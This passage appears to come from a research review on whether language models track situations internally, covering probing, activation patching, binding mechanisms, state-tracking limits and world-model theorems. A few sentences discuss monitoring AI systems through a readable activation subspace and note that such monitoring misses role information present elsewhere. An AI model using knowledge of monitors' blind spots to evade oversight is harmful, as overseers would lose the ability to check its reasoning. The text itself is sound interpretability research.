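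Simple probes first identify which tokens represent a name, country, job or food, and which specific one each token represents. The method then pairs each country, job or food with the name whose activations match it best. It compares them in a "binding subspace", which consists of 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of the model's activations.

To find the subspace, Feng and colleagues first erased the information about who lived where. They moved the activations for the two names to a midpoint, and did the same for the two countries, so that the model could do no better than chance. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to a name's activations and one to a country's, that made the model answer correctly again. As a check, they swapped two people's activations within the subspace, and the model's answers about where they lived swapped too.

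The probes were trained on simple templates about two people and tested on the same facts rewritten as short stories and then translated into Spanish. The table compares probing with asking the model directly. Overlap is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Method | Measure | Templates | Stories | Spanish stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
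| Asking the model | Overlap | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model | All six propositions right | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Propositional probes | Overlap | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Propositional probes | All six propositions right | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Same probes, random subspace | Overlap | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The last row is a random-subspace control, which uses the same probes for names and attributes but compares them in 50 random dimensions. A method that finds every attribute but assigns half of them to the wrong person gets three propositions right out of nine in total, an overlap of 0.33. So the random subspace held no useful information about which attributes belonged to which person.

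The probes also worked in some cases where the model's answers were wrong. When the text began with "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers about the templates were completely right only 7% of the time, but the probes scored 98%. After Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer wrongly about Spanish texts, its answers had no overlap with the facts, while the probes had an overlap of 0.68. In a test of gender stereotypes, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman when the text rules it out, the probes were less biased than the answers but still biased. The stereotype seems to have affected the model's representation of the text as well as its answers.

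The texts state all these facts, and none of them change. The probes therefore recover a textbase with the right bindings, which Tang and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for entity tracking. The comparison also became unreliable with three people because it didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

### Roles that a list of words leaves out

All these methods require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a small subspace of activations that people can read as words. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word. The words whose directions are most active at a token suggest which concepts the model is using there. Anthropic's *A global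 workspace in language models* (2026) compares this subspace to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

The subspace accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in activations, but swapping one concept for another within it strongly affects the model's output. This effect makes the subspace attractive for monitoring AI systems. But a list of active words might be the same whether the model plans to deceive its user or the user plans to deceive the model. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the subspace also represents who does what to whom.

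In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a person in a sentence acts or is acted on. The probe used activations from the end of the sentence in three open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The sentences came in sets of four, with the person in either role and mentioned either first or second, so word order couldn't reveal the role. For example, the doctor acts in both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor".

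| Activations given to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| All except the readable part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random subspace of equal size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The readable part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Chance is 50%. The readable part was no better than a random subspace of the same size, and removing it hardly affected the probe. Nonlinear probes didn't change this. Someone who monitored only the readable words would miss a distinction present elsewhere in the activations.

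The near-perfect scores come from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of words. When Dawlah and colleagues held out a whole pair, such as driver and passenger, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 30%, well below chance. This happened with every set of activations, which suggests a problem with the test. At the token for the person, accuracy on new pairs was 59–64% with the full activations and 51–52% with the readable part. So the models represent who treated whom, but these probes didn't find a general code for "the one who acts" that works reliably with any pair of people.

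### Does the model use what the probe finds?

The language model may never use the information that a probe finds. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, trained BART on the beaker instructions in the same way as the original study, then gave it a choice of next instructions. Some of these were impossible given the beakers' current contents, such as draining an empty beaker. The model chose a possible instruction 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for choosing at random. When its training also required it to write out the beakers' contents, it chose a possible instruction at least 70% of the time.

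Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation through a causal intervention, in which they change the representation and see whether the output changes as predicted. Li, Nye and Andreas took two texts that started with the same beaker contents. One text emptied the first beaker, and the other emptied the second. They copied the second beaker's activations from the text that emptied it into the other text, so that both beakers should count as empty. The share of generated next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 20% to 58% for BART and from 38% to 75% for T5.

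This seems to conflict with Toshniwal's result, but the intervention used simpler, computer-generated texts in which a single instruction had just emptied a beaker. The models may have relied on that easy fact and little else about the beakers.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited an Othello model's activations so that the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves in the altered position. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for positions that could never occur in a real game. Nanda and colleagues did equally well by adding the direction that their linear probe had found to the activations, so the model uses the same representation that the probe reads.

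The model doesn't always depend on the full board to predict legal moves, though. From about halfway through a game, it often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read from its activations. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the model probably used the board alongside other methods.

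An edit can also change a model's answer without changing the situation it represents. Dawlah and colleagues pushed Gemma-3-12B's activations along a direction associated with acting or being acted on. This made the model more or less likely to name the doctor as the one who treated someone, while a random push of the same size had almost no effect. But the push changed the contrast between "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" no more than a push for someone who wasn't in the sentence did. It may have changed how likely the model was to say "doctor" without affecting its representation of who treated whom. The edits may also have been too weak, because a separate check of the editing method failed on all three models.

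When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active readable directions at the person's token, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%. Removing random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. The other two models showed no clear role-specific damage from either removal. So in at least one model, a subspace from which a probe can barely read the role still matters for working out that role. The model might, for example, have to read the person's identity there before it can assign the role.

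An intervention is most convincing when it changes what the model infers from a fact as well as its answer to a question about that fact. In the cellar story, one could edit the activations so that the probe indicates that the torch is still in the box. The model might then answer "torch" when asked what is in the box only because the edit made that word more likely. But if it also continues the story with Nora reaching back into the box for a light, it is probably using a representation of the box's contents.

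| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Always give the commonest label, or assume nothing changed | The labels are so skewed that guessing works |
| Run the same probe on an untrained network | The probe gets the answer from the text or does the work itself |
| Give each word an arbitrary, fixed label | The probe memorises words |
| Hold out whole stories, templates or word pairs | The probe recognises familiar examples |
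| Use a random subspace of the same size | Any part of the activations would do as well |
| Edit the activations and check the consequences | The model has the information but doesn't use it |
| Make an unrelated edit of the same strength | Any disturbance would have the same effect |

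## Whether models update the situation as they read or work it out when asked

A model that correctly answers that Nora's box is empty may have represented it as empty since she took the torch out, as the strong standard requires. Or it may have combined the relevant sentences only when it read the question, which is enough for the weak standard. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to study how the model produces it. They started with texts that state a few facts and never change them.

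### How a model keeps two people apart

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short passages about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models do this with binding identifiers, internal labels that mark Alice and France as one pair and Bob and Thailand as another. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching label. In their account, the activations are simple sums:

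activations at "Bob" = (vector for Bob) + (name label 2)

activations at "Thailand" = (vector for Thailand) + (country label 2)

If this is right, a researcher can swap the labels without changing the names or the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country labels by averaging over many passages. To swap the labels, they added this difference to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second. LLaMA 30B had answered at least 99% of the questions correctly, but after the swap it answered at most 3% correctly, because it now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. When they swapped the labels on the names too, the labels matched the original pairs again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

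The labels aren't specific to capital cities. The researchers replaced the labels in passages about three people with labels from passages about coloured shapes, and the model still got 71% of the questions right, compared with a third for guessing. Every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families used such labels, although in one question-answering task a model linked facts in another way.

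These labels are in place before the question arrives, so the models build part of a situation model while they read. But the labels only record which things belong together in a stated fact, and don't show what happens when a later sentence changes that fact.

### From a question back to its answer

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the route from a question to its answer in Llama 7B. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". Nothing moved. The route runs through 72 attention heads, which do four jobs in turn:

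1. At the first "F", heads collect information about that clause, including its place in the list.
2. At the "F" in the question, heads look back to the first "F" and copy the place.
3. At the final "the", heads copy the place from the "F" in the question.
4. At the same "the", other heads use the place to find "apple" and make that word more likely.

The heads pass along something like "third in the list" until the last step, when they move the word "apple" itself. When the researchers replaced the output of all but these 72 attention heads with average values, the model still got 66% of the questions right, the same as the intact model. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it got almost none right. Further training on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy to 82%, and the same 72 heads could still provide at least 88% of that performance. So the training seems mostly to have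 improved an existing mechanism.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar process in stories about what characters believe. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. The researchers call the process a "lookback". While reading, the model stores a piece of information together with an address that identifies what it is about. The question later produces a matching pointer, and attention uses the pointer to find the address and fetch the information. In Llama 3 70B, they located the steps at these layers:

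| Layers | Token | What the activations hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Each character and container | Whether it came first or second |
| 33–38 | Each drink | The order of its character and container (the address), and the drink's own order |
| By 34 | Last token of the prompt | The order of the character and container in the question (the pointer) |
| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | The order of the right drink |
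| From 56 | Last token of the prompt | The drink itself |

To check this, they ran the model on a second story in which Carla came first and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea". They then copied the last token's activations from the second run into the first. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations must have encoded "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

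A model can't predict while reading which facts it will need later. The researchers suggest that it therefore learns to store facts with addresses rather than work out the answer to every possible question in advance.

In their stories with witnesses, the answer depends on two facts. If the text says that Bob can see what Carla does, Bob should also know what is in her container. The model stored a marker at the sentence about seeing and used it later, at the question and answer tokens. The researchers tentatively think it then retrieved the information about Carla. If so, the model worked out what Bob believed when a question made it relevant, not when it read that he could see her.

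### Losing the place in a long list

Retrieval by position works well for two or three facts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested it on lists of up to 20 groups and found that models also rely on two other kinds of information. To tell them apart, they used pairs of texts like these:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. The question is what Tim loves.
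- Alternative: Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. The question is what Ann loves.

They copied the last token's activations from the alternative into the original, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the copied activations contain:

| Information copied from the alternative | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Positional: look at the second pair | jam |
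| Lexical: look for what goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: look for the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The reflexive kind lets the model answer questions like "Who loves tea?" When the model reads "Tim", it hasn't yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" at Tim's name. It has to find the name through a pointer to the name itself. The researchers confirmed that the activations at this layer held a pointer rather than the answer. When the alternative text's answer was "cod", a word missing from the original, copying these activations over didn't make the model answer "cod".

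In Gemma 2 2B, position almost completely determined the answer at the start and end of a 20-item list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the positional signal often led to a neighbouring item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of item i as

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · 1(i = l) + w_ref · 1(i = r)

Here p, l and r are the list positions indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive information. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each 1(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the researchers estimated the weights w from the model's behaviour. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against Gemma's probabilities. Using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all items as equally likely (0.50). The same mixture appeared in nine models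 with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Adding 10,000 tokens of filler between the items weakened the lexical signal and nearly erased the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first item. A model can therefore bind every fact correctly while reading and still answer with Joe's drink when asked for Pete's, because it retrieves the answer from a slightly wrong position.

### Probing for every box at once

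None of these experiments included a change of state. Tang and colleagues returned to the box task with objects going in, coming out and moving between boxes. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of prompts ending in, for example, "Box 1 contains the". If the model had built up the whole situation while reading, the probes might recover the contents of every box, not just the one being queried.

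They trained one probe for each of 100 objects. The scores below are for CodeLlama 13B and count only objects that the text mentions.

| What the probe predicts | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven boxes the object is in, if any | 12% | Below 30% |
| Whether the object is in the box the question names | 50% | About 90% |

A third set of probes reliably detected whether the text had mentioned an object. So the final activations contained information about objects in other boxes, but not about which box each was in. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models don't keep track of the whole situation, but gather the information relevant to one box once the question names it.

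The 90% figure overstates how well the probes for the queried box did, because most of the objects in a text are in some other box. These probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and only 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Probes a word or so earlier, at the box number in the question, did far worse, at 36% and 9%, so the model does seem to combine the information at the very end.

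A model could also spread the situation across the text, storing each box's current contents at the latest sentence about that box. Tang and colleagues tested this by probing at the box numbers in the sentences that describe changes. In CodeLlama, the probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. In Llama, the figures were 51% and 15%. However, Tang and colleagues ran this test only on the last layer. The lookback experiments found binding information in the middle layers, so a record of each box might exist there and fade by the last layer. A linear probe can also miss information that the model represents in an unexpected form, as happened with the Othello board.

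Another reason for caution is that the models didn't do the task very well. With no solved examples in the prompt, CodeLlama gave a completely correct list at most 23% of the time and Llama 26–56% of the time, depending on the number of changes. With two solved examples, Llama's accuracy rose to 57–91%. Tang and colleagues saw signs that examples may change how CodeLlama tracks objects, so the probing results might not hold when the prompt includes them.

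Once asked about the box, the models seem to gather all the relevant sentences in parallel instead of working through the changes in order, one layer after another. If they worked in order, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Instead, probes could read the earlier contents at about the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately.

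### A removal that applies everywhere

Gathering everything in parallel works easily enough for objects put into a box. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles "Put the watch into Box 1" much like a statement that the watch is in Box 1, and passes the position along in the same part of its activations. Removing an object is harder to handle because the model has to leave out an object that the text connects with the box.

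The models handle a removal by tagging the object as removed. After a text described removing an object from one box, the models ranked that object lower among the possible answers, even if the question was about another box. Probes could detect a "removed" tag at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence. Erasing the tag at the object's name often restored the object to the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. So the tag that affects the answer marks the object as removed without specifying which box it came from.

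This works in the standard box task, where there is only one of each object. But the tag should cause an error if a text puts a pill in Box 0 and a hat in Box 3, then says to remove the hat from Box 0, and the model has to say what Box 3 contains.

| Text | Actual state | What a model with a general tag does |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3 | Box 3 holds the hat | Binds the hat to Box 3 |
| Remove the hat from Box 0 | No change, since Box 0 has no hat | Tags the hat as removed |
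| Box 3 contains the | The answer is "hat" | Finds the hat, then suppresses it because of the tag |

A tag for "hat, Box 0" wouldn't cause this error, because the question is about Box 3. A general tag would, and it would also explain the earlier failures with the two pills and with the object that goes into another box. Tang and colleagues tried to repair all three failures by erasing the tag at a single layer.

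| Situation | CodeLlama 13B: failures | Failures repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: failures | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text removes the hat from a box that doesn't hold it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold a pill and one pill is removed | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| A removed object goes into another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The repair rates are for whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic, and the 50% for Llama comes from only a handful of failures out of 300 problems. Still, erasing the tag fixed most of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. It fixed far fewer of CodeLlama's failures when an object returned, perhaps because the model also has to detect that the object went back in after it came out. Llama almost never failed in that situation, so the larger model has some way for a later event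 to override an earlier one.

Erasing tags isn't a practical remedy, because someone has to know which removals don't apply to the question. Erasing every tag would bring back objects that really had gone.

### Models that do combine changes

Transformers, the design most language models use, can learn to combine a series of changes correctly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

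Suppose the objects start in the order A B C. The text swaps the first and second objects, then the second and third, then the first and second, then the first and third. Applying the swaps one at a time gives B A C, B C A, C B A and finally A B C. A model can also combine neighbouring swaps before applying them to the starting order. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and the last two move the last object to the front. These moves cancel out, so the final order is again A B C.

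Many of the trained models combined pairs of changes in one layer, pairs of those results in the next, and so on, until a single result covered the whole sequence. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar method to determine which of the remaining orders was correct. Li, Guo and Andreas found no models that replayed the changes one by one. They identified these patterns by using probes and copying activations between runs.

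Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the length of those they were trained on, and much less accurate on longer ones. The models without the odd-or-even shortcut generally did better on the longer sequences.

These models differ from Tang and colleagues' in two ways that probably matter. First, they were trained to give the current state at every step, whereas a model reading ordinary text rarely needs to know the contents of every box after every sentence. Second, a swap doesn't name the objects it moves, so a model can't find the answer by collecting the sentences that mention them. Tang and colleagues suggest that when the objects are named, models don't need to track changes step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in natural language.

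### Why the number of layers matters

Each layer computes a token's activations only from the previous layer's activations at that token and earlier ones. A model with 80 layers can therefore perform at most 80 steps that each depend on the one before, however long the text is, before it produces its next token. If it used one layer for each change to the situation, it could track only 80 changes. Combining neighbouring changes takes far fewer layers, because each layer doubles the number of changes covered. The number of layers needed grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of changes, so a hundred changes need about seven layers and 64,000 need about 16.

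So a large model that learns this method has enough layers for any realistic text, but no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. Theorists have shown that, under a standard but unproved assumption about the power of shallow circuits, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can track arbitrary rearrangements of five or more objects over sequences of every length. Some easier problems avoid this limit. For example, an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can track whether a light is on or off when each press of its switch reverses it.

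In practice, transformers have trouble learning to track state well before they reach the theoretical limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained transformers with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. They didn't fully learn the hardest problems, which include swaps, even at these lengths. Li, Guo and Andreas's smaller models did learn to track 100 rearrangements, possibly because their training supplied the right state after every step.

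The same experiments included Gated DeltaNet, a design that keeps a table of numbers and revises it at each token, which makes it better suited to updating a situation while reading. When trained directly on the tasks, these networks learned the hardest problems at the training lengths and solved the easier classes at up to 64,000 changes. But a 7-billion-parameter model that combined this design with attention and was trained on general text scored no better than chance on the hardest problems at any length. A model may therefore not learn to maintain the state from ordinary text, even if its design allows it.

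### Writing the state down

A chain of thought gets around the limit on layers. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. In the example with four swaps, the model can write "B A C" after the first swap, then apply the second swap to that, so each step combines only one swap with one written state. This probably explains much of why Llama 3 70B's score on the object-swapping task rose from 38% to 90% when the prompt asked for its reasoning.

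Tang and colleagues offer another explanation for the box task. The "removed" tag at the box number, which does identify the box, becomes harder to read as the number of changes grows. If models write out intermediate states, the tag has to last for only a short stretch of text. But erasing the tag didn't change the models' answers, so it's unclear why keeping it readable would help.

A written state also has weaknesses. If the model writes "B C A" when the order is "C B A", it will apply every later swap to the wrong order. It may also leave out facts that matter later. When a chain of thought begins only after the whole story and the question, the model is still working out the situation when asked, though more carefully. An AI agent that writes notes after each action comes closer to the strong standard, because it updates the record before it knows which facts it will need.

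### Does assembling the facts on demand count?

Tang and colleagues' models probably don't meet the strong standard on the box task, though the untested middle layers leave some doubt. The models bind objects to boxes and tag removals while reading, so they have more than a list of words. But they mostly don't combine the sentences into one current state until they reach the question, so their representation before then looks more like a textbase with good cross-references than a situation model.

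Working out the situation only when asked shouldn't by itself rule out having a situation model, since people often read without keeping track of everything. In the tidying stories, Drożdż and Heilbron found that two models with about 70 billion parameters kept track of objects better than people did. It would be strange to say those models lack a situation model only because they worked out the situation later than a perfectly attentive person would.

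How the models combine the facts is a more serious problem than when they do it. Someone who hadn't been paying attention to the hat could still represent the situation later, by rereading the text and working out that removing a hat from Box 0 doesn't affect the one in Box 3. A model that finds the hat and then suppresses it, regardless of the box, has combined the right sentences in a way that doesn't correspond to any situation. Combining facts only when asked should count as using a situation model if the result respects which object is where and what happened in what order. CodeLlama 13B often fails this test. Llama 3.1 70B does much better when a removed object goes into another box, but still loses the second pill in about a quarter of cases.

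The leading models of late 2026 may work differently. The largest model in Tang and colleagues' study dates from 2024, and apparently no published study compares probes for the whole situation with probes for one box in a current frontier model. StateBench included four frontier models but measured only their answers. Their failures on long series of swaps show a limit on what they can work out, but don't show whether they try to do it as they read or when asked.

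Even without access to activations, researchers could give these models the problems about the hat, the two pills and the returned object. They could also ask the same question before the text in some trials and after it in others. A model that tracks every box as it reads should do about equally well either way. If it does much better when the question identifies the relevant box in advance, it probably wasn't tracking the others.

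## Reasons to expect that following instructions requires a situation model

In most of the tests so far, a model answered questions about a text or assigned probabilities to its next words. Following an instruction means choosing actions, which may not require a representation of the situation. A cook can follow a recipe line by line without knowing why dough rises, but there are two independent reasons to think this approach has limits. Experiments on people show when understanding a system helps them operate it, and theorems about idealised agents show what an agent must know if it succeeds at enough different goals.

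### Operating a device with and without an explanation

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983; journal version 1984) compared people who learned how a device worked with people who learned only the steps for operating it. The device was a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights, and the goal was to make one of the lights flash.

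Forty people took part. Twenty were taught how the panel worked, and the 20 in the rote group were not. The first group read that the panel fired the phasers of the Starship Enterprise. In this description, power flowed through an energy booster into two accumulators, the knob selected one of them, and the matching button sent its energy to the phasers. The group also studied a diagram and had to answer every quiz question correctly before going on.

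Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. If the main accumulator failed, for example, they had to turn the knob to the secondary one and press the other button. Four of the procedures contained steps that the lights showed were pointless, so the researchers could see who would skip them.

| Measure | With the explanation | By rote |
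|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct, all three tests together | 80% | 67% |
| Correct after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Took a shortcut after a week, when there was one | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The shortcuts are the most relevant result here because nobody had taught them. In the second test, Kieras and Bovair asked people to shorten the procedures if they could. Accuracy hardly changed in the group with the explanation (82% to 81%) but fell from 70% to 60% in the rote group. Shortening a procedure safely requires knowing which steps will make a difference in the present state. If the booster's light stays dark after the power comes on, no energy can reach either accumulator, so trying to fire is pointless. People could infer that the booster was broken, an unstated fact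 about the current situation, by combining the light with what they knew about the device.

### Where learning by rote was enough

The explanation took 19 minutes to learn on average and saved less than 13 minutes of training, so someone who needed only those ten procedures, and only that day, would have been ready sooner if they had learned them by rote.

The saving was also uneven. It was statistically reliable for only three of the ten procedures: the first one and, for each of the two normal procedures, the first malfunction that involved switching to the other accumulator. The rote group was slightly faster on three procedures. After a week, both groups carried out the first normal procedure almost perfectly (99% with the explanation and 95% without).

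In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light is on but the phasers don't fire. This means the phasers themselves are broken and the secondary accumulator can't help, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. Although those with the explanation knew enough to work out the right action, after a week only 11% of them handled this case correctly, compared with 21% of the rote group. Kieras and Bovair think that people had merged the malfunction procedures into one habitual rule, which was to try the other accumulator before giving up.

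The explanation even made people more likely to conclude wrongly that the device couldn't work and so fail to press a firing button. This mistake made up 28% of the errors in the group with the explanation and 5% in the rote group.

In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. The five with the explanation averaged 7.4 actions to find their first working procedure, which required at least 7. Four of the five without it started with an easier procedure that required 5, but they averaged 26. In the first round of malfunctions, the group without the explanation averaged 23.1 actions per problem, compared with 9.2 for the group with it. By the third round, the group without the explanation averaged 8.2, about the same as the other group in the second round.

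So trial and error led to equally good procedures in the end, which was possible because pressing a wrong button on this panel did no harm. Someone with access to a company's files can't safely learn what each command does by trying them all.

Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, explains that knowing how the device works helps because it lets people infer the exact steps. Knowing its overall function or the principles behind it is not important. The 1983 report gives the example of the telephone, which almost everyone can use without knowing how the system works. Dialling a number requires no inference about exchanges, so knowing about them doesn't help.

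Both groups could see the same lights but differed in their knowledge of how the device behaves, which is closer to a world model. The results therefore don't directly compare people who know the current state with people who don't. The benefit came partly from using knowledge of the device to work out a state that the lights only partly indicated.

### Remembering instructions and carrying them out

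A few studies suggest that following instructions takes more than a textbase, because people who remember a text equally well can differ in how well they perform the task. In 1999 Glenberg and Robertson taught people about using a map and compass. Some got only the description, while others also saw which part of the compass each term referred to. The two groups did about equally well on a written test, but the second was better at following new instructions with a real map and compass. Diehl and Mills had found a similar difference in 1995. Handling a device while reading about it helped people perform the task more than it helped them recall the text.

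In the 1980s, Peter Dixon studied an earlier step, in which the reader turns written directions into a plan. He found that people read directions for a simple drawing faster when the overall aim (a wagon, say) came before the component steps (a rectangle with two circles underneath). Dixon concluded that readers build a plan with the overall action at the top and fit the steps into it. A rectangle is easier to place in the plan once the reader knows it is the body of a wagon.

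Part of this advantage may not carry over to language models, because they can access the exact words of an instruction throughout a task. But they still have to infer any steps the instruction leaves out.

### What an agent must know to achieve many goals

The theoretical argument doesn't depend on how an agent's memory works. An early version is the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem shows only that the regulator always responds to a given state in the same way, so a regulator that did the same thing in every state would qualify.

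Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time. The agent has at least two actions and always sees the current state.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. They note that this class of goals includes following instructions.

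The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 50% of the time. The theorem is that such an agent's choices determine an approximate world model, which estimates the probability of each outcome of each action in each state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its first action for each one can compute these estimates without access to its activations.

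### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot pulls a drawer, which either opens or sticks. It opens with probability p = 0.8, but we don't know that and want to find out from the robot's behaviour. We offer it a goal with two alternatives:

- First turn left, then pull the closed drawer ten times, with at most k openings.
- First turn right, then pull the closed drawer ten times, with more than k openings.

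Whichever way the robot turns first, it then has to keep returning to the drawer and pulling. Only the first turn is a real choice, and a good agent picks the direction that is more likely to succeed. We repeat the question with higher values of k to see when the robot changes direction.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Right |
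| 7 | 32% | 68% | Right |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Left |

The best possible agent switches from right to left at k = 8, and dividing 8 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.8. (The published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing, which would give 0.75.) An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at 8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.6 could switch at 7, 8 or 9, so the estimate could be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

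Doing this for every state, action and outcome yields the whole world model. The robot's choices depend on the probability closely enough for someone else to recover it, so the robot must contain that information, though it may never have represented "0.8" as a number. The theorem doesn't show where the information is or whether the robot uses it to plan.

### How accurate the model has to be

The difference between the estimate and the true probability p is at most

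√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt at the drawer takes two sub-goals, getting there to pull it and seeing the outcome, and the first turn takes one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. For p = 0.8, the largest possible errors are:

| Attempts | Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
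| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, but the guarantee is weak for short goals. At depth 5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.30, so the estimate for the drawer could be as low as 0.5. Many everyday instructions have about five steps, and the theorem guarantees little knowledge in an agent that can follow only those.

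It also requires little knowledge of rare events. If an action has an unusual outcome 1% of the time, the bound at depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.0105. This is larger than the outcome's probability, so the agent could behave as though the outcome never happened. But the rare outcome may be the one that matters, such as a backup that fails without an error message.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on random experience, then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The estimates improved even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, the researchers had built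 these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents, but it doesn't show that agents trained in other ways would acquire a world model.

### Goals that need no model

This requirement doesn't apply to an agent with only one-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect at those goals, its choices can't be used to learn anything about the probability that a given action will have a given result. To open the drawer on its next move, the robot needs to know that pulling works better than pushing, but not how often either works. If all actions were equally likely to work, any choice would be perfect, however likely that was.

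A short instruction, such as "Put back whatever you moved," may take dozens of steps to follow. "Answer in three sentences" sets a one-step goal even though the answer takes many tokens, because writing them doesn't require the model to know how anything outside the answer would change.

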